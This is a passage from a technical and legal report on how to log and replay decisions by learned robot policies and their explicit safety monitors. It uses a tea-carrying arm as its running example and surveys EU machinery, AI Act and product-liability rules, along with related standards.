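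The remedy is to compute every sum in the network's largest layers in a fixed order and to use only operations whose rounding a standard specifies exactly. With these changes, all the text matched across the three GPUs in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and question set. In the twelfth, the text for one problem still differed because of a part of the network that the method doesn't cover.

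Image generators are a closer comparison for many VLAs, because both can turn random noise into an output by diffusion or flow matching. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested six image generators. Repeating a run on the same GPU with the same settings produced the same image down to the last bit. Changing the setup usually changed the image, even with the same noise. FLUX 3 Klein, a flow model, produced almost the same images in 16-bit arithmetic when it processed several requests together, with an average similarity of 0.999, where 1 means identical. On a different GPU, the similarity fell to 0.70.

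Neither study tested robot policies, whose outputs are much smaller than an image or a page of text. There is less evidence for robots, but it agrees with these studies. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026) describes a network that assigns each frame of robot video to a code in a fixed vocabulary of actions. Of 10,240 assignments, 2.5 to 8% differed between two types of NVIDIA GPU. VLAs such as OpenVLA also choose their actions from a fixed set of tokens, so a rounding difference could change which action they choose.

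Small differences can also grow over a run. *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a simulation in which several learning agents move through a shared space. When the researchers repeated 832 experiments with the same code and random seeds on a mix of ordinary processors, only 389 gave identical results. One experiment gave 1.60 collisions on one type of processor and 2.00 on another, and each machine gave the same figure when it reran the experiment. An investigator who replays a run on a different type of processor could therefore consistently get a different number of collisions from the original.

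### Inputs that a policy replay can miss

Replaying a policy's decision exactly requires every input that affected the action, including some that are easy to overlook, such as the random noise from which a diffusion or flow policy starts. Operators could log the random number generator's seed, but this reproduces the noise only if the replay uses the same generator and has already drawn the same number of values. Storing the noise itself is safer. For a chunk of 50 actions with seven numbers each, this takes 1.4 kB, or about 40 MB over an eight-hour day at one chunk per second.

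An exact replay requires the same images the policy received. Ordinary video compression discards detail, so replaying from a compressed recording gives the policy slightly different inputs. Many policies shrink each image before using it, and three colour images of 224 by 224 pixels take only 0.45 MB uncompressed. At one chunk a second, that is 13 GB a day, compared with 54 GB for compressed video from the same three cameras. With the noise and these images, an investigator can replay each chunk directly from the log, so an error in one doesn't carry over into the next. If the policy keeps a memory of earlier steps, the investigator also needs its logged internal state or has to replay the run from the start.

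Batch size, the number of observations processed together, is a less obvious input. A robot with its own computer usually processes one observation at a time, while a server that controls several robots may group their requests. Grouping changes the order in which numbers are added, and in Cooper and colleagues' tests it altered up to 25% of the compared texts on a single type of GPU. An investigator who replays thousands of logged images in large groups to save time may therefore introduce differences that did not occur on the robot.

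Timing matters too, because many robots compute the next chunk while they execute the current one. Suppose the arm executes one action every 20 milliseconds and skips any actions whose time has passed. If the model takes 200 milliseconds to compute a new chunk, the robot starts that chunk at its eleventh action. If a busy processor increases the delay to 240 milliseconds, the robot starts at the thirteenth. The delay can also change which image a decision uses. In an example by Huang and colleagues, a planner computes a command every 20 milliseconds from the latest objects detected in camera images, and one slow detection makes it use the second image instead of the third. For each chunk, the log should therefore identify the image used, when the computation started and finished, and the first action the robot executed.

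### Asking "what if" in a simulator

Policy replay can take its inputs from the log for every chunk, but simulation replay has to continue from its own results. After the investigator changes the braking distance, the arm reaches positions it never reached in the real run, so the log has no images of the kitchen from those positions.

Contact between objects is especially hard to repeat. *GPUSimBench* (2026) explains that rounding differences can change which contacts a GPU simulator handles first and when it stops refining its solution. These effects add up over a long run with many contacts. A cup that barely stays in the gripper in one simulation may slip in the next, even with the same settings.

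Average scores vary less than the results of single runs. *RoboDojo* (2026) reports that policies received consistent overall scores on three GPUs of the same model, despite small differences in the simulation. An investigator should therefore run the scene many times and report how often each outcome occurred.

Agreement between simulations doesn't show that they match reality. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) cautions that a real run and a simulated run from the same starting position may be only weakly correlated. To get a steadier estimate, it averages simulated results from 20 starting positions within a 2 cm square around the real one. In ManiGuard's matched tests, violation rates in simulation hardly correlated with those on a physical arm, which casts doubt on using simulation to answer safety questions.

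The investigator should first simulate the accident with nothing changed. Suppose the simulated arm spills the tea in 160 of 200 runs from slightly different starting positions, but in only 10 of 200 when it starts braking at 0.91 m. This would be fair evidence that earlier braking would have helped. If the arm spilled the tea in only 5 of the 200 unchanged runs, the simulation would be missing something important about the accident, and its results for earlier braking would deserve little weight.

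The simulated person is another weakness. The simplest choice is to have them follow their recorded path, but a real person might have stepped back or come closer if the arm had slowed earlier. The investigator can try several plausible reactions and report whether the answer depends on them.

Repeating the scene with the real arm doesn't eliminate variation. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) describes tests in which a low-cost arm ran the same trained policy twice on the same ten object placements. The scores differed between repetitions, and a diffusion policy was the least repeatable of the four policy types tested.

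### A practical standard

Operators should require a bit-exact replay of the explicit monitor, in which the robustness and the verdict match the log to the last binary digit. This is achievable because the monitor's arithmetic is simple. Taking a minimum or maximum involves no rounding, so the order of the values doesn't matter. A single subtraction is rounded, but all processors that follow the usual floating-point standard round it the same way. If the replay differs at all, the log or the program must differ from the original.

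The replay must use the same operations as the robot, because two formulas that are equal on paper can give different results at the threshold. Suppose the estimated distance is 0.7 m, the error margin is 0.2 m and the rule applies below 0.5 m. On paper, 0.7 − 0.2 is 0.5, so the rule doesn't apply. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, the subtraction gives 0.49999999999999994, so the rule applies. But if the program compares 0.7 with 0.5 + 0.2, the sum is 0.7 and the rule doesn't apply. The log must also keep every digit of the inputs. If the arm moved at 0.2504 m/s and the log contains 0.25, the replay may accept a run that the monitor rejected.

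A robot policy's decision can in principle be replayed bit for bit if the operators keep a second computer of the same type. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that does this for language models. Each request fixes the software package, GPU type, driver version, random seed and method of choosing words, and a verifier reruns it and compares the results byte by byte. The paper comes from the company that sells the system, and it assumes that the verifier has the same type of GPU. Robots may remain in use long after their processors are out of production, so investigators also need a test that works on other hardware.

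*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) argues that bit-exact agreement should not be the only test when robot evaluations run on different hardware. It calls for evaluations to follow the same documented procedure and for their overall results to agree within the uncertainty of a limited number of runs. A single logged decision has no average to compare, so operators can set a tolerance instead. They rerun the policy on a large set of logged observations, using each type of computer an investigator might use, and measure how far the proposed speeds differ from the logged ones. If the largest difference is 0.004 m/s, they might set the tolerance at 0.005 m/s.

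They need to publish this tolerance before an accident, because afterwards they could choose one wide enough to hide a discrepancy. They should also run the previous version of the policy on the same observations. If its proposals also fall within the tolerance, a match doesn't show which version was running.

A difference within the tolerance can still matter near a threshold. If the logged proposal is 0.22 m/s and the replay gives 0.224 m/s, both are below the tea rule's limit of 0.25 m/s, so the policy was about to slow down enough in either case. If the log contains 0.248 m/s and the replay gives 0.252 m/s, the difference is still 0.004 m/s, but only the logged value is below the limit.

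The same check applies to distances from the camera network. The verdict at 0.4 s had a robustness of −0.02 because the distance, after allowing for the error margin, was 2 cm below the threshold. A replay within a tolerance of 0.5 cm cannot reverse that verdict, but one within a tolerance of 3 cm could turn the violation into a pass. With the larger tolerance, the investigator should report that the replay does not independently confirm the verdict.

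A tolerance on the final distance can miss a problem earlier in the calculation. Suppose the network counts an object as a person when its detection score is at least 0.5. If the score changes from 0.501 to 0.499, the network no longer counts the object as a person, and the nearest recorded distance might jump from 0.46 m to 2 m. Similar changes occur in language models when two tokens are nearly tied. Cooper and colleagues found that making the rounding differences ten times smaller makes these changes about ten times rarer but doesn't eliminate them. The log should therefore contain the detection score as well as the distance, so that an investigator can recognise a decision that was almost a tie.

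| Replay | What counts as agreement | What to archive |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | identical robustness and verdict, to the last bit | every value the monitor used, in full precision and in order; the rule, scales and error margins; the monitor's program and compiler settings |
| Policy | difference within the published tolerance, and both values on the same side of every threshold | the weights; the exact images, joint readings and instruction text; the noise and any internal state; the constants that scale inputs and outputs; batch size and number format; GPU type, driver and library versions; the timing of each chunk |
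| Simulation | unchanged runs usually reproduce the accident; results reported as shares of many runs | the simulator's version and settings; the models of the arm and objects; the starting state and its uncertainty; the assumed movements of people; the seeds and the outcome of every run |

Even a careful list of inputs can omit one that nobody knew about. Cooper and colleagues found that one language model's standard template inserted the current date into every prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, the model produced different text on up to 37.6% of problems for that reason alone. The change looked like a hardware effect until they held the date constant. Operators can look for such gaps by replaying a few ordinary tea deliveries every month, on a different day and a different computer from the original run.

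## What do law and standards require of monitors and their records?

From 2027, European Union law will require many robots to keep some of the records an investigator needs, although mainly for the authorities. The main text is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Its Annex III lists the health and safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone may sell it or put it into service. Manufacturers do not have to follow technical standards, because they may meet these requirements in another way.

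The Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use that fall under EU rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. An arm sold to carry tea in private kitchens might count as such an appliance, but the same arm sold to a care home probably would not. The regulation also lets exhibitors show a non-compliant robot at a trade fair if they display a visible sign stating that it does not comply and protect the people present. A humanoid shown this way could therefore lack the required records.

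### Records under the Machinery Regulation

Suppose the arm works in a care home. Sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 of Annex III contain four duties that bear on its records.

| What the machine must do | Which machines | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the installed software it needs to operate safely | all | at all times |
| Collect evidence of interventions in its software and of changes to the software or its configuration | all | no period given |
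| Log data about interventions, and the versions of safety software uploaded after sale | all | five years after the upload |
| Record data on how its software-based safety systems reach safety-related decisions | those with "self-evolving" behaviour, designed for varying levels of autonomy | one year after collection |

Section 1.1.9 uses "intervention" for legitimate or illegitimate interference with hardware or software, such as a technician changing the tea rule's threshold, so the word probably doesn't cover the monitor braking the arm. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the European Commission's guide to the regulation treats that section and the five-year log together, in a chapter on protection against corruption.

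The five years run from the upload, however long the software stays in use. If a technician installs version 3 of the tea rule in March 2027 and it runs for six years, the duty to keep its log entry ends in March 2032, a year before the version is retired. To find out what rule a version number refers to, an authority can consult the technical documentation, which the manufacturer must keep for at least ten years. It can also request the source code of safety-related software if it needs the code to check compliance.

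The one-year duty comes closest to requiring a log of the monitor's verdicts. It applies if the machine has self-evolving behaviour, but the required records concern the machine's safety software. An explicit monitor around a self-evolving policy must therefore keep decision data even though the monitor's own rule never changes. The agricultural machinery association CEMA, in *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, interprets the duty as storing data each time the safety software makes a decision.

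The regulation doesn't define what counts as data on a decision. A manufacturer could store only "violated" and a time and argue that this qualifies, though an investigator couldn't recompute anything from it. The tea monitor's small records take up 144 MB a day, or about 53 GB a year. If the camera network's decisions also count, and explaining them requires the video, a year of footage from three cameras takes up about 20 TB.

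The five-year and one-year records both exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity with Annex III when a national authority makes a reasoned request. This provision gives no access to a resident scalded by the tea or to the resident's insurer. If a machine meets all the requirements but still presents a risk, the authority must require the manufacturer or another responsible company to remove the risk, or to withdraw or recall the product. The authority could therefore act against a monitor that had correctly applied a dangerous limit.

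Annex III also restricts how a learned signal may alter a rule. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A network that raises the arm's speed limit when it predicts with high confidence that nobody is near would be hard to reconcile with these requirements. A network that only lowers the limit fits them much better, provided that slowing down creates no new hazard.

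### Which learned components need outside assessment

Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves, but for the six categories in Part A of the regulation's Annex I, they must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The Machinery Expert Group's *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026) confirm that there is no exception for these categories. Two of the six are safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such systems built in.

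The rule is milder for the categories in Part B, which include logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people. The manufacturer may declare conformity itself if it fully applies harmonised standards (European standards written at the Commission's request) that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body for these too.

For the arm with the tea, the likely results are:

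| Component | Category | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit rule that the robot's manufacturer builds in | neither part | the manufacturer |
| Explicit rule sold separately as a logic unit | Part B | the manufacturer, if harmonised standards cover everything; otherwise a notified body |
| Light curtain sold separately | Part B | as above |
| Camera network that detects people for the rule, if it counts as self-evolving | Part A | a notified body |
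| Learned policy on whose behaviour the risk assessment does not rely | probably neither part | the manufacturer |

An explicit monitor can therefore keep the learned policy out of Part A, because the monitor performs the safety function. If the manufacturer instead relied on a policy trained to slow down near people, the policy itself would perform that function. The monitor still needs outside assessment if a learned network supplies its distances, but not if they come from a radar or light curtain with fixed processing.

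The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) limit the assessment to the embedded learned system, so a certificate for the camera network does not cover the whole robot.

Which learned systems need outside assessment depends on the meaning of "self-evolving", which the European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023) does not define. Most VLAs and camera networks learn during training and then run with fixed weights. The certification company Intertek (2025) argues that these frozen models also count as self-evolving, because their behaviour comes from a learning process. Intertek sells assessments, so it has a commercial interest in a broad reading, but Recital 54, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, gives that reading some support. It justifies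 outside assessment by the systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity. A frozen network is as opaque and as dependent on its training data as one that keeps learning.

The ordinary meaning of the words favours the narrow reading, since a network with fixed weights doesn't evolve. Recital 55 exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A network with fixed weights fits the first half of that phrase fairly well, but the second half describes conventional code.

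The one-year duty to record decisions is worded almost identically. On the narrow reading, a robot with a frozen policy would not need a notified body for its camera network or a record of its monitor's decisions. The Commission's guide will not be binding, but it may settle how authorities approach the question. IBF Solutions reports that the Machinery Expert Group approved four chapters of the guide on 5 November 2026, but that the editors had not yet fully agreed on the text about AI-based safety functions.

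### The Digital Omnibus and the AI Act's logging rules

The EU's AI Act places separate duties on "high-risk" AI systems, which include certain safety components of products. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* lists automated logs among them. Three articles set out the logging duties:

- Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help to identify risky situations and support monitoring after sale.
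- Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
- Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers, the organisations that use the system, such as the care home.

These articles do not bind machinery directly. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. The only parts of the Act that apply to products under Section B are the rule that classifies a system as high-risk, a provision on real-world testing and some closing articles. Freshfields (2026), in *EU AI Act unpacked #34*, describes this exclusion as one of the most contentious points in the negotiations. Supporters argued that two sets of rules for the same machine would duplicate work and hinder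 innovation.

The high-risk duties are meant to return through the Machinery Regulation. The Omnibus obliges the Commission to add AI requirements to Annex III of that regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules the Commission adopts under powers given to it by law. The acts must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 12, as well as Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73. The French occupational-risk body EUROGIP notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the effect will depend on what the acts contain.

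Article 26 is missing from the list, so manufacturers may have to keep the logs they control while the care home has no matching duty for logs on its own server. That would be a serious gap, because many robots store their data on site.

However, a robot for private homes falls under the Radio Equipment Directive if it has Wi-Fi and counts as a household appliance. That directive is still in Section A, so the AI Act's logging articles could apply to the robot directly from August 2028, but only if its AI is a safety component and the directive requires a third-party assessment of the robot.

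The change has also left some official guidance out of date. In its recommendation sheets, the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery still expects notified bodies to check learned safety components against the AI Act's technical requirements. That advice is based on an article that no longer applies to machinery.

### Evidence for an injured person

The new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, gives the scalded resident a way to obtain records. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and takes effect through each member state's law. Claimants who present enough facts and evidence to make their claim plausible can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can also require the manufacturer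 to present the evidence in an understandable form. A distance of 0.46 m is easier to present this way than a failure score of 0.61.

If a manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, the product is presumed defective. The same presumption applies if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and the directive's recitals extend this to products that lack legally required logging. A robot arm that was legally required to record its monitor's decisions but didn't could therefore be presumed defective. Courts can also presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions, and a good log may be its best evidence.

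Disclosure covers only evidence that the manufacturer has. If the care home holds the only copy of the log, the resident may need other national rules to get it. The time limits also differ. The resident has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, of the injury, the defect and who is responsible. If the tea scalds them in March 2028, they may be able to sue until March 2031, but the duty to keep the monitor's decision data ends in March 2029. Operators should lock the records of any injury for much longer than a year.

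### Standards

Harmonised standards are voluntary, but once the Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a machine that complies with it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. In April 2026 the Commission was still preparing its first decision to cite standards under the new Machinery Regulation, according to the Machinery Expert Group. The construction equipment association CECE reports in *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* that the Commission aims to carry over the vast majority of existing standards. EUROGIP points out that no harmonised standard yet covers AI under the regulation. Until one does, the Omnibus lets manufacturers of high-risk systems rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act.

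ISO 10218:2025 contains the formula for the protective separation distance and sets out which safety functions an industrial robot needs and how reliable they must be. A typical benchmark is performance level d from ISO 13849-1, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of operation. This limit covers faults in the control system, such as a failed relay, but not cases where a camera network works as designed and still fails to recognise a person.

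ASTM F3269, a standard practice for run-time assurance in aircraft, describes the same basic arrangement as the Simplex architecture. An aviation authority can accept the standard as a way of showing compliance with its rules. The standard does not cover ground robots, but their developers could borrow the design.

IEEE 7001, published in 2021, defines levels of transparency from 0 to 5 for each of several groups, including users, certification bodies and accident investigators. The standard doesn't require manufacturers to reach any particular level, but a buyer could do so in a contract, for example by demanding a higher level for investigators than for the public. Winfield, who proposed the ethical black box, led the group that wrote the standard.

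Standards for the newest robots are less advanced. ISO has been preparing ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that must actively balance, which includes most humanoids. ISO/IEC TR 5469, from 2024, covers AI in functional safety, but as a technical report it contains no requirements. It distinguishes uses of AI by their influence on the safety function. A learned policy that is well separated from an explicit monitor therefore raises fewer difficulties than a network that makes the safety decision itself. ISO and IEC have been working on a specification with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A European draft, prEN 50742, is meant to add technical detail to the Machinery Regulation's rules on protection against corruption.

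### California's recorder for automated vehicles

California's Vehicle Code is more concrete about automated vehicles. It requires a separate mechanism that stores the automated system's sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The mechanism must keep the data in read-only form until someone extracts them, and the data must remain available for three years after the collision.

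For an investigator, this is better than the Machinery Regulation in some respects. The law specifies the data to record and the period before the event that they must cover, so recording only the monitor's verdict would not be enough. Sensor data can also show a person the perception software missed. But the rule depends on a collision, so neither a near miss nor a robot arm spilling tea on someone without touching them would trigger this kind of recorder.

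### The three tests of auditability, and replay

These laws and standards differ in how far they let an outsider read a monitor's rule, recompute its verdict and trace the action that followed.

| Rule | Status | Read the rule | Recompute the verdict | Trace the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | binding from 20 January 2027 | authorities, on request | possibly, from one year of decision data on self-evolving machines | not expressly |
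| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | binding on other high-risk AI from December 2027 or August 2028; not directly on machinery | no | only if the logged events include the inputs | only if the logged events include the action |
| Delegated acts for machinery | not yet adopted; due to apply by 2 August 2028 | open | open | open |
| Product Liability Directive | binding through national law, for products sold after 9 December 2026 | through a court, if the evidence exists | same | same |
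| ISO 10218:2025 | voluntary | yes, for the separation formula | no | no |
| ASTM F3269 | voluntary; for aircraft | yes, for the monitor's limits | no | no |
| IEEE 7001 | voluntary | depends on the level chosen | depends on the level | depends on the level |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | advisory | no | no | no |
| ISO 25785-1, ISO/IEC TS 22440, prEN 50742 | in preparation | open | open | open |
| California Vehicle Code | binding on automated vehicles in California | no | partly, from sensor data | partly |

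None of the binding rules requires anyone to replay a monitor's decision. The Machinery Regulation requires that users be able to test the safety functions where applicable, and manufacturers must describe any test procedures needed. Such a test could show that a robot arm now brakes when someone approaches, but not what its monitor computed on the day of an earlier accident.

Article 73 of the AI Act could do more to preserve evidence after a serious incident. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. The delegated acts must reflect this article, so a similar duty may apply to robots by August 2028. If the robot scalded someone with tea, the duty would stop the manufacturer from replacing version 27 of the policy before informing the authorities. Without that version, nobody could replay the policy's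 decision.
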